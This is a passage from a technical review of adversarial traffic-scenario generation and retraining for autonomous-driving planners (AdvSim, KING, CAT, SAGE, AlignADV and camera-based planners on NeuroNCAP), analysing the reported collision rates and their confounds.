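| P3, original | 6.8% | 14.0% | 13.1% | 32.0% |
| P3, retrained | 5.3% | 11.6% | 10.8% | 17.7% |

The retrained planners collided less often in all eight comparisons, but P3 improved much less on scenes made for other systems. Its collision rate fell by 45% on its own scenes and by 17 to 22% on the others. Some of those other scenes were hardly adversarial for P3. Before retraining, it collided in 6.8% of the scenes made for the imitation planner, less often than in the unaltered recordings (8.5%). The drop in collisions on those scenes after retraining shows that P3 planned somewhat better in general, as it also did on the recordings.

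PLT's result on the scenes made for P3 is more informative. Those scenes were much harder for PLT than the recordings, with a collision rate of 22.2% compared with 12.1%. Retraining lowered the rate on the generated scenes to 15.1%. The supplement has no figures for planners retrained on hard recorded scenes, so it is unclear how much of this drop required generated scenes.

### KING retrained a planner that only copies

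AIM-BEV, the planner that Hanselmann and colleagues fine-tuned, is a much cleaner test of imitation. It learns only by copying an expert's waypoints, and it has no perception errors because the simulator draws its bird's-eye grid from the true positions of the road, the lanes and the other vehicles. Any crashes must therefore come from the planning or the limits of the grid.

AIM-BEV receives one grid at a time, with no earlier frames. The grid shows where other cars are and which way they point, but not how fast they are moving, and it shows nothing behind the planner's own car. In the cut-in, a neighbouring car moving at 9 metres per second looks the same as one moving at 15 until the gap has visibly changed. For a planner like this, learning to avoid cut-ins is partly learning to keep more distance from every nearby car.

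The expert that supplies the labels has access to other vehicles' speeds and controls, which AIM-BEV does not receive. *Supplementary Material for KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) explains that the expert predicts the positions of all vehicles within 30 metres by assuming that each will repeat its current throttle and steering, for one second on ordinary road and four seconds in junctions. If a predicted position overlaps with its own, the expert sets its target speed to zero. It has no access to the adversaries' future actions, so hindsight is less of a problem in KING's labels than the main paper's description of accurate forecasting suggests. *LEAD* (2025), a later study of planners in the CARLA simulator, found that mismatches between expert and learner can measurably limit how well the learner drives.

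The expert also drives slowly, at 4 metres per second by default and 5 in junctions, and its description includes braking but not swerving to avoid a collision. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in 4.2 metres from 5 metres per second, but needs 37.5 metres from the 15 metres per second of the invented cut-in. Stopping is therefore a much better escape at KING's speeds than on a fast road, and we cannot tell from the experiment whether escapes copied from the expert would work as well at higher speeds.

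AIM-BEV had originally trained on 91,000 samples (12.6 hours) of the expert's driving from six of CARLA's simulated towns. These regular data already included some of CARLA's hand-written dangerous situations. For the critical data, Hanselmann and colleagues attacked AIM-BEV in four of the six towns with four adversaries per scene. This gave around 300 scenarios that the expert could solve but in which AIM-BEV crashed. They held out 20% for testing, with no ego starting position shared between the training and test sets.

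The critical data came to about 8,000 samples. Mixed in at their natural proportion, they would have made up 8% of the total, but Hanselmann and colleagues set their share of each training batch at 40%. Each critical sample therefore appeared

$$\frac{0.4/8{,}000}{0.6/91{,}000} \approx 7.6$$

times as often as each regular one, close to the eightfold repetition that Seyam and colleagues later used.

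### The results of fine-tuning AIM-BEV

The researchers tested the fine-tuned planners in closed loop on the held-out KING scenarios and on 82 short routes through junctions in Town10, a CARLA town absent from both the regular and the critical data. They filled Town10 with 156 other vehicles, the maximum for that town, and gave every route a hand-written scenario in which several vehicles enter the junction at once.

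In the table, route completion is the percentage of the route that the ego vehicle drives before it gets stuck or leaves the route. The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks with every collision or broken traffic rule. The driving score is the product of the two, averaged over all routes.

| Measure | No fine-tuning | Regular data only | Critical data only | Critical and regular data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
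| Held-out KING: collision rate (%) | 100.00 ± 0.00 | 57.14 ± 0.00 | 28.57 ± 0.00 | 28.57 ± 0.00 |
| Town10: collision rate (%) | 17.48 ± 1.86 | 19.51 ± 0.00 | 6.10 ± 0.00 | 8.13 ± 0.70 |
| Town10: route completion (%) | 93.86 ± 0.14 | 95.66 ± 0.51 | 91.92 ± 0.19 | 94.42 ± 0.36 |
| Town10: infraction score | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.90 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.00 | 0.96 ± 0.36 |
| Town10: driving score | 86.74 ± 0.67 | 86.85 ± 0.62 | 88.37 ± 0.41 | 90.20 ± 0.00 |

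The last column lists a spread between runs of 0.36 for the infraction score and zero for the driving score. These are probably misprints, since the driving score depends on the infraction score and could hardly stay constant if the infraction score varied that much.

The other spreads come from running the same trained network through the test three times with different random seeds. A spread of zero means only that the collision count was the same each time. Fine-tuning a second network on the same data might give a different count, but the table doesn't show whether it would.

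The collision rates of 57.14% and 28.57% on the KING scenarios are four sevenths and two sevenths, so the number of held-out scenarios must be a multiple of seven. Since 20% of around 300 scenarios were held out, there were probably 56 or 63. If there were 56, the original planner crashed in all of them, the one fine-tuned on regular data crashed in 32, and the two that trained on critical data crashed in 16 each.

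### Why more ordinary training avoided 43% of the crashes

AIM-BEV learned nothing new about adversaries from fine-tuning on regular data alone, yet its collision rate on the KING scenarios fell by 43 points, compared with 71 for the best versions. The way the test set was built explains this drop. KING kept only scenarios in which this exact network crashed, so the starting rate is 100%. The adversaries' paths then stayed fixed, so a planner can avoid some of these crashes just by arriving a little earlier or later.

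In an example with invented numbers, the old planner drives 50 metres to a junction at 5 metres per second and arrives after 10 seconds. The adversary blocks its lane from 9.5 to 10.8 seconds as it crosses, so they collide. The fine-tuned planner drives at 4.5 metres per second, for reasons unrelated to the adversary, and arrives after 11.1 seconds, when the lane is clear. The test counts this as an avoided crash, although the two would have collided if the adversary had crossed half a second later.

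Hanselmann and colleagues ran the regular-data control to measure this effect. The 28 points left after subtracting the control's 43 overstate the improvement in collision avoidance, because the critical data may also change the planner's general driving style, and by more than further ordinary training does. With 40% of each batch drawn from scenes where the expert often had to stop, AIM-BEV could become slower near junctions in general and so avoid still more of the fixed paths. The 28 points therefore reflect some mixture of skill and caution, in proportions that can't be determined from the KING scenarios.

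AdvSim's adversarial test probably has the same weakness. The supplement lists P3's 17.7% next to the original system's 32.0% under scenes made for P3, which suggests that both versions were tested on the same fixed set. Neither paper reports attacking a planner again after retraining it.

Even with this help, AIM-BEV still crashed in two sevenths of the held-out scenarios, all of which the expert had solved.

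### The Town10 junctions are the better test

The Town10 scenarios were the same for every planner, and nobody had tuned them to AIM-BEV's movements. The original planner crashed on only 17.48% of the routes, so on most of them an arbitrary change in its driving would not look like progress. The researchers chose Town10 because their planners had the most trouble there in early trials, which could make later results look slightly better than they were. Fine-tuning on regular data, the control, brought no improvement in Town10, which addresses this concern.

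Each planner drove 82 routes three times, for a total of 246 drives. The original planner's crash rate corresponds to 43 crashes, and its spread is consistent with 13, 14 and 16 crashes in the three runs. The planner fine-tuned on regular data crashed 16 times in each run, at the top of that range, so its crash rate of 19.51% is weak evidence that it got worse. The planner fine-tuned on the mixture crashed 20 times in total, and the one fine-tuned on critical data alone crashed 15 times. Both crashed far less than the original, but they differ by only one or two routes per run, which is too few to tell which avoids crashes better.

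These planners also came close to the limit of what they could achieve by copying the expert, which itself crashes on 3 of the 82 routes. Training on the mixture closed about two thirds of the gap between the original AIM-BEV and the expert.

The other Town10 scores help rule out some unattractive explanations for the lower collision rate. A planner that avoided collisions by refusing to enter junctions would complete less of its routes, but the mixture's route completion is slightly higher than the original's. The planner also does not appear to have swapped collisions for other offences. Each collision with another vehicle multiplies a route's infraction score by 0.60, so crashes on 8.13% of routes should lower the average score from 1 to about 0.97. The reported score is 0.96, so running red lights or stop signs can have lowered it only slightly further. None of these measures would show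 whether the planner had merely become slower, because a slow drive to the end of the route still counts as complete.

Town10 was a new town, but it tested the planner on familiar kinds of danger, because KING's critical scenarios started from routes through junctions and the regular data included hand-written scenarios from the same simulator. Longest6 is a CARLA benchmark with long routes that also cover rural roads and highways in dense traffic. Hanselmann and colleagues report a driving score on it of 35.38 before fine-tuning on the mixture and 38.84 after. The spreads are 1.55 and 2.96, so the 3.46-point improvement is uncertain. The supplement gives neither a regular-data control nor a collision rate for this benchmark.

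AIM-BEV was also a weak driver by later standards. *LEAD* reports that the TransFuser v6 planner more than doubled the best previous results on Longest6 v2, a newer version of the benchmark. A planner that crashes on one junction route in six still has many easy mistakes to correct, and about 240 generated scenarios may help less once a planner has stopped making them.

### Would other difficult scenes have worked as well?

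KING's control shows that more ordinary driving could not produce the Town10 improvement, but a better selection of existing data might have produced some of it without an adversarial search. The regular data already contained some hand-written dangerous situations, and KING did not test making them 40% of each batch. AdvSim's control did something similar with hard recorded scenes, and it recovered most of the benefit.

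Hanselmann and colleagues compared KING with a simpler way of making new scenes. They took the adversary that came closest to a collision and, one or two seconds before the closest approach, moved it at random by up to one or two metres and turned it by up to 15 degrees, then let the scene continue. Depending on the settings, this caused a crash in 43 to 61% of scenes, and the expert could avoid between 48 and 66% of those crashes. About a quarter to a third of the starting scenes therefore became usable training examples, compared with roughly 60% for KING. The researchers did not fine-tune a planner on the randomly altered scenes, so we don't know whether it would crash more often in Town10 than one fine-tuned on KING's scenes.

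## Does it help to generate new crashes as the policy changes?

AdvSim and KING each retrained a planner on a fixed set of attacks. Closed-loop adversarial training instead keeps generating new attacks against the current policy.

The main evidence comes from CAT, a method developed by Zhang and colleagues. Their policy crashed less often when the adversarial scenarios were continually regenerated during training than when they were prepared in advance. They trained the policy from scratch with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than by imitation.

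### How CAT chooses an attack

Zhang and colleagues describe training as a contest between the policy and the traffic:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\; J(\pi, f)$$

$J$ is the total reward that the policy $\pi$ collects when the traffic behaves as $f$, and $\mathcal{F}$ contains only traffic that resembles real driving. The generator searches for the traffic that minimizes the policy's reward, and the policy learns to maximize its reward in that traffic. A collision brings a penalty and ends the drive, so causing one is the surest way to lower the reward. The generator can therefore search for the adversary path most likely to cause a collision.

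To keep that path realistic, CAT chooses it from a list of predictions. DenseTNT, a neural network trained on recorded traffic, takes the first second of a scene and proposes 32 paths that one chosen vehicle might follow over the next eight seconds, each with a probability. CAT gives path $i$ the score

$$\text{score}_i = P_i^{Op} \sum_{j=1}^{5} P_j^{Ego}\, P_{ij}^{Coll}$$

where $P_i^{Op}$ is DenseTNT's probability for the path. The sum runs over the policy's five most recent drives through the same scene, and $P_j^{Ego}$ is the probability of the actions the policy took on drive $j$. $P_{ij}^{Coll}$ is zero if the two vehicles never touch. If they first touch at step $k$, it is $0.99^k$, with ten steps to the second. A crash after two seconds counts as 0.82 and one after eight seconds as 0.45, because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

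In each training episode, CAT draws a recorded scene at random, scores the 32 paths and resets the simulator with the highest-scoring one in place of the adversary's recorded path. The policy drives through the scene and learns from the result, and CAT stores the drive for the next time this scene comes up. The adversary does not react during the drive, so the policy can escape by braking. *SEAL* (2024) instead gives the adversary a learned policy that responds to the ego vehicle as the scene unfolds, and reports over 20% higher task success for the ego vehicle than earlier closed-loop generators.

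CAT's attacks lag slightly behind the policy. CAT picks at random from 400 training scenes, so each scene comes up about once every 400 episodes, and its five stored drives go back about 2,000 episodes.

Regenerating attacks this often is practical only if each one can be generated quickly. CAT needed 3.3 seconds per scene, compared with 153 seconds for STRIVE, the generator of Rempe and colleagues. At those rates, 10,000 attacks would take about nine hours with CAT and almost 18 days with STRIVE. CAT was also no less effective. On 100 test scenes, it made an already trained reinforcement-learned policy crash in 69% of cases, compared with 66% for STRIVE.

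### Two attacks on a changing policy

The hypothetical cut-in shows how CAT's scoring changes with the policy. Suppose CAT has stored two drives, one in which the ego vehicle holds its speed and one in which it brakes, and DenseTNT has proposed two paths for the neighbouring car.

| Adversary path | Probability in traffic | Collision with the steady drive | Collision with the braking drive |
|---|---|---|---|
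| Early cut-in | 0.30 | After 2 s (0.82) | None (0) |
| Late cut-in, then hard braking | 0.10 | After 3 s (0.74) | After 4 s (0.67) |

Early in training the policy mostly holds its speed, so let the steady drive have a probability of 0.8 and the braking drive 0.2. The scores are

$$\text{early: } 0.30\,(0.8 \times 0.82 + 0.2 \times 0) \approx 0.20, \qquad \text{late: } 0.10\,(0.8 \times 0.74 + 0.2 \times 0.67) \approx 0.07.$$

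CAT chooses the early cut-in, which is both more common in traffic and good enough to cause a crash. After many episodes the policy has learned to brake, and the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.9:

$$\text{early: } 0.30\,(0.1 \times 0.82 + 0.9 \times 0) \approx 0.02, \qquad \text{late: } 0.10\,(0.1 \times 0.74 + 0.9 \times 0.67) \approx 0.07.$$

Now CAT switches to the late cut-in. If the policy later forgot how to handle the early one, its new drives would raise that score again and CAT would switch back. A set prepared against the human driver's recording, in which the ego vehicle holds its speed, would contain the early cut-in throughout training.

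The example also shows a shortcut in CAT, which scores each candidate path against the policy's old drives when, in theory, it should use the policy's response to that path. In the stored drive, the policy braked because the neighbour cut in early. If the neighbour stays in its lane until later, nothing prompts the policy to brake at the same moment, so it may not be where it was in the stored drive, and the predicted crash may never happen. Zhang and colleagues considered predicting the response with a network trained on human drivers, but they used old drives because a half-trained policy does not drive like a human. Like KING, CAT may therefore miss some attacks that would work.

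### What CAT's experiment found

Zhang and colleagues rebuilt 500 recorded traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in MetaDrive, a lightweight driving simulator, and used 400 for training and 100 for testing. The policy receives the ego vehicle's speed and heading, directions to the next points on its route, and distances measured by 72 simulated laser beams with a range of 50 metres. This input is much simpler than camera images and makes other vehicles easy to detect.

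The experiment compared four ways of training the same kind of policy. One version drove only in recorded traffic. Another faced rule-based attacks, which bend the adversary's path through points on the ego vehicle's route. A third faced attacks selected before training, using CAT's scoring, to hit the human driver's recorded path. The last faced attacks that CAT regenerated throughout training.

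All four then drove the 100 test scenes twice, first in log replay and then under a re-attack, in which CAT generated new adversary paths against the finished policy. The re-attack avoids the timing problem of KING's fixed test scenes.

| Training | Log replay: crash rate | Log replay: route completion | Re-attack: crash rate | Re-attack: route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.89% ± 1.95 | 72.91% ± 2.05 | 43.33% ± 1.13 | 63.48% ± 1.46 |
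| Rule-based attacks | 15.61% ± 1.98 | 62.42% ± 3.99 | 30.31% ± 3.33 | 56.68% ± 4.66 |
| Attacks prepared in advance | 17.15% ± 1.80 | 68.89% ± 1.05 | 36.96% ± 1.66 | 63.48% ± 1.46 |
| Attacks regenerated by CAT | 13.43% ± 0.88 | 72.47% ± 2.04 | 28.15% ± 1.63 | 67.62% ± 1.89 |

Training with CAT lowered the crash rate by 6.46 percentage points in log replay and by 15.18 points under re-attack, about a third of the original rate in each case. The policy still completed as much of its routes in recorded traffic as the one trained only on recordings. Training on attacks prepared in advance also lowered the crash rate, but by only about 42% as much in each test.

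Two policies have the same reported route completion under re-attack, 63.48% ± 1.46, even though their crash rates differ by more than six points. This may be a copying error. Such an error would not affect the crash rates, but we can't tell from this table whether prepared attacks helped or hurt route completion under attack.

Even the best policy crashed in more than one in eight recorded scenes without any adversary, and it completed less than three quarters of its routes. As with AIM-BEV, a planner that rarely crashes may not improve by the same amount.

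### Was it the regeneration that helped?

CAT's advantage may not come from updating its attacks as the policy changed, because the prepared attacks differed from CAT's in other ways too. They targeted the human driver's recorded path, while CAT targeted the policy's own drives. A policy that reaches a junction two seconds after the human did may never meet the adversary prepared for it. The prepared attacks also stayed the same in each scene, whereas CAT could use up to 32 different adversary paths per scene during training.

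CAT's advantage could therefore come from targeting the right driver, from varying the attacks, or from updating them as the policy changes. To find out, researchers could attack a half-trained policy once and continue training it on those same attacks. They could also pick one of the 32 paths at random in every episode, which would provide variety without targeting. Zhang and colleagues report neither experiment.

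The rule-based attacks further weaken the case for regeneration. They ignore what the policy has learned, but training on them still reduced the crash rate under re-attack to 30.31%, only about two points above CAT's result, with a spread of 3.33 points. These attacks may work because they are so harsh. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025) ran both generators against a policy trained only on recorded traffic. The rule-based attacks crashed it in 66% of scenes and CAT's attacks in 30%, although many of the rule-based paths required movements that a real car could hardly make.

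So training against a crude attack that never adapts can prevent almost as many crashes as CAT. CAT has a clearer advantage in route completion, which is about 10 points higher in log replay and 11 under re-attack. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to over-cautious driving after rule-based training.

### Raising the difficulty gradually

CAT attacks in every episode, including the first, when the policy can barely stay in its lane. Nie and colleagues worried that frequent, aggressive attacks this early would destabilize learning, and that a policy trained mostly on attacks would forget how to drive in normal traffic. They therefore use a dual curriculum, a schedule that raises both how aggressive the attacks are and the share of episodes that contain one.

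This requires a generator with adjustable aggressiveness. CAT has no such setting, and Nie and colleagues also found that it sometimes chose implausible paths, such as a car spinning in place. Their generator, SAGE, starts from the same DenseTNT network and fine-tunes two copies of it on pairs of paths, where one path in each pair is preferred. A path that stays on the road and clear of background vehicles always beats one that does not. Between two acceptable paths, one copy gives danger a weight of 0.9 and realism 0.1, and the other copy reverses the weights. Each copy learns by minimizing

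$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^w)}{\pi_{ref}(\tau^w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau^l)}{\pi_{ref}(\tau^l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $\tau^w$ is the preferred path and $\tau^l$ is the other. $\pi_\theta$ gives their probabilities under the copy being tuned, and $\pi_{ref}$ gives them under the original DenseTNT. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when, relative to the original network, the copy makes the preferred path more likely and the other path less likely. The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss ties the copy to the original.

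Nie and colleagues then blend the two networks weight by weight:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{real} + \lambda\,\theta_{adv}$$

The generator is the realistic copy at $\lambda = 0$ and the dangerous one at $\lambda = 1$. Values in between give intermediate behaviour without further training. In one example, the same vehicle goes from keeping its lane to cutting in aggressively or braking suddenly as $\lambda$ increases.

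$\lambda$ rises steadily during training. The weight on danger in the final choice of path rises from 0.5 to 1.0, and the share of episodes with an attack grows from 10% at the start to 90% at the halfway point. If both grow linearly, then a quarter of the way through training, half of the episodes include an attack, chosen with a danger weight of about 0.63. In the cut-in example, neighbours would at first drift toward the lane marking and only later swerve across and brake.

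Nie and colleagues trained TD3 policies on 300 scenes and tested them on 70 others, all selected from the 500 that Zhang and colleagues used. The attacks in this table come from SAGE at its most aggressive setting.

| Training | Log replay: collision rate | Log replay: route completion | SAGE attacks: collision rate | SAGE attacks: route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 23% ± 2 | 72% ± 4 | 44% ± 6 | 62% ± 4 |
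| Rule-based attacks | 13% ± 0 | 63% ± 4 | 33% ± 2 | 50% ± 4 |
| CAT | 18% ± 5 | 67% ± 2 | 37% ± 4 | 58% ± 2 |
| SAGE with dual curriculum | 16% ± 5 | 77% ± 2 | 31% ± 2 | 69% ± 3 |

The policy trained with SAGE had the highest route completion in both tests. It also had the lowest collision rate under attack, but only by two points over the policy trained on rule-based attacks, even though SAGE had generated that test. In recorded traffic, the rule-based policy collided least, and the two-point difference between the SAGE and CAT policies is one or two of the 70 scenes, well within the spread.

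The comparison does not isolate the effect of the curriculum, because SAGE also uses a different generator. The improvement in route completion might come from the gradual schedule or from more plausible attacks. To separate these two explanations, someone would have to train on SAGE at full aggressiveness from the start, or put CAT's attacks on the same schedule.

### Attacks that the policy can learn from

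Much of the same team later studied which attacks are worth training on. In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) argue that a reinforcement-learned policy learns little from a crash it could not have avoided. Every action receives roughly the same penalty, so the policy cannot tell good actions from bad ones. It may also become cautious everywhere, because only staying away from other vehicles helps. The team's method, AlignADV, changes both the generator and the choice of scenes.

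The generator is again DenseTNT, tuned with the loss above, but preferences between paths come from a different test. A rule-based expert, which knows the exact future of every other vehicle, drives against each of 32 candidate paths. A path counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of its route, and solvable paths are preferred over unsolvable ones. If the expert fails against all 32, paths that let it get further are preferred. Tuning reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20 (about 4% to 0.1%). The remaining attacks were just as close, with an average minimum time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would touch if they kept their speeds, of about 0.58 seconds before and after tuning.

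Only four percent of CAT's candidate paths were unsolvable, but they probably made up a larger share of the attacks that the policy met, because CAT favours candidates that cause a crash.

The other half of AlignADV decides how often each scene appears. *Lamarck's Driving School* (2026) describes log replay, curricula and adversarial training as different ways of setting the same thing, the mix of scenarios that a policy trains on, and proposes optimizing that mix directly. AlignADV adjusts it with a network that predicts whether the current policy would succeed in a scene, without running the simulation. The network's inputs include

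- the policy's actions in 149 standard situations, which Mei and colleagues call its behavioural fingerprint;
- its actions at 20 moments from an earlier drive through the same scene;
- estimates, from the policy's own value networks and those of two trained experts, of how much reward would follow.

AlignADV gives each scene a sampling weight of $1 - \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the policy's predicted chance of success. A scene with a predicted 20% chance of success therefore comes up eight times as often as one with a 90% chance. AlignADV updates the predictions every 25,000 training steps. This weighting would work poorly with a generator that produces unsurvivable scenes, because those scenes would have $\hat{p}$ close to zero and come up most often.

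AlignADV also keeps some old attacks. Its library holds up to five adversarial versions of each recorded scene, and when that limit is reached, a new version replaces the oldest. The policy therefore trains on both new and earlier attacks, which should make it less likely to forget how to handle the earlier ones.

The predictor is right about 73% of the time. In the tenth of cases where it is most confident of failure, it is right 88.5% of the time. The fingerprint contributes little. Without it, overall accuracy drops by 0.1 points, and accuracy in that tenth drops to 87.4%.

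Mei and colleagues trained TD3 policies on 382 Waymo scenes and tested them on 98. The last three rows use the solvable generator but choose scenes by a method other than random sampling.

| Training | Normal traffic: crash rate | Normal traffic: route completion | Adversarial traffic: crash rate | Adversarial traffic: route completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% ± 2.70 | 73.69% ± 1.99 | 40.31% ± 1.49 | 65.77% ± 1.05 |
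| CAT | 15.95% ± 1.30 | 75.73% ± 1.53 | 35.77% ± 1.95 | 67.68% ± 2.39 |
| Solvable attacks, random scenes | 14.79% ± 2.57 | 77.84% ± 1.14 | 33.27% ± 1.34 | 70.10% ± 1.54 |
| Scenes chosen by fixed difficulty | 14.70% ± 2.32 | 74.47% ± 2.44 | 35.50% ± 4.37 | 66.21% ± 3.69 |
| Scenes chosen by past results | 14.85% ± 1.07 | 77.13% ± 0.69 | 34.97% ± 1.85 | 69.22% ± 1.31 |
| Scenes chosen by predicted success (AlignADV) | 11.80% ± 1.78 | 79.30% ± 1.54 | 31.37% ± 3.51 | 71.66% ± 1.93 |

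The full method has the best average in every column. Its crash rate was about four points lower than CAT's in both normal and adversarial traffic. Making the attacks solvable accounts for 1.2 points of the reduction in normal traffic and 2.5 in adversarial traffic, and the new sampling accounts for the rest. Several of these differences are no larger than the spreads, so the evidence is stronger for the full method than for either part alone.

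Under attack, choosing scenes by fixed difficulty or by past results gave higher crash rates than choosing them at random. Focusing on hard scenes is evidently not enough if the estimate of difficulty is out of date. But the predictor's advantage over random choice in this test is only 1.9 points, with a spread of 3.5.

Mei and colleagues also report that AlignADV needed 40.6% fewer training steps than CAT to bring the crash rate in normal traffic below 16%. That threshold favors AlignADV, because CAT finished at 15.95% and so fell below 16% only near the end of its million steps. A threshold of 17% might have given a much smaller saving. The step count also excludes the work done before the policy's training begins, when the expert has to drive against the candidate paths and many saved policies have to drive through the scenes to provide examples for the predictor.

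### How well has CAT's improvement held up?

Both later papers trained policies with CAT again, and the crash rate in recorded traffic fell both times, but by less than in the original experiment. It fell by 6.5 points in the original, by 5 in the experiment by Nie and colleagues and by 2.7 in the one by Mei and colleagues.

The results differ more on adversarial scenes. Nie and colleagues tested their policies on scenes generated by both CAT and SAGE. On the CAT scenes, training with CAT lowered the collision rate from 45.4% to 29.8%, almost exactly the drop that Zhang and colleagues found. Mei and colleagues measured a drop of only 4.5 points, but they do not make clear which generator produced their adversarial test scenes. If it was their own, the CAT-trained policy was tested on a kind of attack it had not been trained on, which would explain at least part of the smaller drop.

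### No imitation-learned version so far

Every policy in these experiments was trained by reinforcement learning. *RCG* (2025), which draws on real crashes to generate its attacks, also trains its ego vehicle by reinforcement learning, with a setup adopted from *SEAL*. A brief search of research papers found no experiment that kept generating new attacks while an imitation-learned planner trained on them, though one may exist.

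The most closely related imitation-learning studies generate their scenes only once. *CriticalScenes* does not adapt its scenes to what the planner has learned. Seyam and colleagues prevented more collisions by training DiffusionDrive on scenes designed to target it than on scripted ones, which suggests that targeting the planner's own weaknesses can help imitation learning too. But they did not attack the retrained planner and train it again, so their result doesn't show what a second round would add.

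CAT's scoring could be used in such an experiment. It needs only a list of plausible adversary paths and a few recent drives by the planner, and an imitation-learned planner can supply those drives as easily as a reinforcement-learned one. Labeling would add work, because an expert program or a solver would have to find an escape after each new attack, and training would have to skip the scene if there was no escape to learn from. KING's expert and the geometric solver of Seyam and colleagues already do this for fixed sets of scenarios.

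Part of CAT's benefit would probably carry over, since continually adding new scenes would make it harder for the planner to memorize the escapes. But new attacks would not teach the planner to recover from its own late braking unless the expert also labeled the states that the planner itself reached, as in DAgger. An imitation version of CAT would probably also need to keep all its earlier examples, as DAgger does, because a planner trained only on escapes from the latest attacks could lose its response to the earlier ones.

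## Does retraining work for planners that drive from camera images?

A planner that drives from camera images has to find the other cars before it can plan around them. Most of the planners discussed so far had an easier job. AIM-BEV received a grid drawn from the true positions of other cars, and CAT's policy measured distances with simulated laser beams. Three recent studies retrained camera-based planners on generated hazards, and most of the planners crashed less in closed-loop tests afterwards. In the clearest result, Seyam and colleagues roughly halved the collision rates of two planners by retraining each on 50 generated scenes.

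### Rendering makes the search expensive

A generator like KING alters the adversary's path a little, lets the planner react, and repeats this many times. A camera planner reacts only to images, so every repetition needs new ones. The graphics engine of a simulator such as CARLA can produce them with little computation. Seyam and colleagues instead used a generative model, MagicDriveV2, to produce photorealistic video. Generating one 5.4-second scene from six camera views takes about 1.4 GPU-hours (hours on one graphics processor).

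Their search makes up to 60 attempts per scene and refines each attempt in 40 steps. If every step needed a new render, a single scene could take

$$60 \times 40 \times 1.4 = 3{,}360 \text{ GPU-hours.}$$

The search would also need gradients through the video, which measure how each pixel changes with the adversary's steering and how the planned path changes with each pixel. Seyam and colleagues estimate that even a search without gradients, which renders each attempt only once, would take roughly 4,300 GPU-hours for 50 scenes.

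### Attacking a copy that needs no images

They avoided this by attacking a surrogate, a stand-in for the planner that works without images. In both planners they studied, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, the perception layers pass their description of the scene to the planning head as a list of numbers, called features. The surrogate keeps an exact, frozen copy of the planning head. In place of the perception layers it has a small network, the adapter, which calculates the features from the true state of the scene:

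$$\hat\pi(b) = f_{head}(A_\theta(b))$$

Here $b$ lists the other road users with their recent motion, the lanes, the ego vehicle's state and the navigation command. $A_\theta$ is the adapter and $f_{head}$ the copied head. To train the adapter, Seyam and colleagues ran the real planner on recorded drives and stored the features $c$ and the trajectory $\tau$ that it produced for each sample. The adapter then learned to reproduce both:

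$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \lVert A_\theta(b) - c\rVert_2^2 + 0.1\,\lVert \hat\pi(b) - \tau\rVert_2^2$$

The adapter has 0.83 million adjustable weights, compared with 86.2 million in SparseDrive and 92.1 million in DiffusionDrive. It can be this small because the planner's own head still produces the decisions.

In the cut-in example, the search can now calculate directly how slightly more steering by the neighbouring car would change the ego vehicle's planned path. It adjusts the neighbour's steering and acceleration so that the neighbour reaches that path just as the ego vehicle arrives. Penalties keep the neighbour on the road, clear of other traffic and within realistic limits. The surrogate replans several times during the attack, and the gradient includes its reaction, which KING's approximate gradient leaves out.

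A search like this tends to find the same attack repeatedly. Seyam and colleagues therefore used a quality-diversity search, which sorts attacks into a five-by-five grid by angle of approach and time gap at contact. Each cell keeps the attack that comes closest to the ego vehicle, so a very effective cut-in can't replace a head-on approach, which belongs in a different cell.

In the end, the method keeps only the closest attack from each recorded scene, so the final 50 may lack variety even though the grid encourages it. The set for SparseDrive mixes cut-ins, head-on threats and vehicles braking in front. The set for DiffusionDrive is mostly cut-ins and has almost no head-on threats, although DiffusionDrive also crashes in more than half of the head-on test scenarios. The search apparently failed to turn one of the planner's main weaknesses into training data. Seyam and colleagues interpret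 the set differently, as a sign of where DiffusionDrive is weak.

The geometric solver then finds an escape for each attack, and MagicDriveV2 renders the scenes that pass. The search takes about 30 GPU-hours per planner and the rendering about 70.

### The planner had usually detected the other car

The surrogate receives perfect information about the scene, so it would be a poor stand-in for a planner that crashes because it overlooks other cars. Seyam and colleagues therefore checked how often such crashes happen. They counted a vehicle as detected if the planner's detections included it in at least half of the observations at 5 to 35 metres. The table shows the results for DiffusionDrive on NeuroNCAP before retraining, as shares of all test drives.

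| Scenario | Detected, crash | Detected, no crash | Missed, crash | Missed, no crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 6.8% | 82.9% | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Oncoming vehicle | 52.5% | 41.7% | 4.5% | 1.2% |
| Vehicle from the side | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All drives | 27.8% | 65.3% | 1.2% | 5.7% |

Missed detections do not seem to explain most of the crashes. DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the drives that ended in a crash, and SparseDrive in 95.8%. DiffusionDrive's figure is still 89.3% if the vehicle counts as detected only when the planner found it in at least 70% of observations. Late detection does not seem to be the explanation either, since DiffusionDrive found the vehicle in 84% of observations beyond 15 metres.

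By the same count, DiffusionDrive had also detected the vehicle in 92% of the drives without a crash. Detection rates were therefore similar with and without a crash, which supports the view that the problem is in planning. But a planner can detect a car and still misjudge its speed or direction, and the table would count the resulting crash as a planning failure. The retraining is better evidence, because it prevented about half of the collisions while the perception layers stayed frozen. The features must therefore have contained enough information to avoid those collisions.

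### Fifty scenes roughly halved the collision rate

*NeuroNCAP* (2024) builds each test from about 20 seconds of recorded driving. It adds a vehicle that stands in the ego vehicle's lane, drifts into it from the opposite direction or crosses from the side. Besides counting collisions, it gives each drive a score from 0 to 5:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if there is no collision} \\ 4\,\max(0,\; 1 - v/v_{ref}) & \text{if the vehicles collide at speed } v \end{cases}$$

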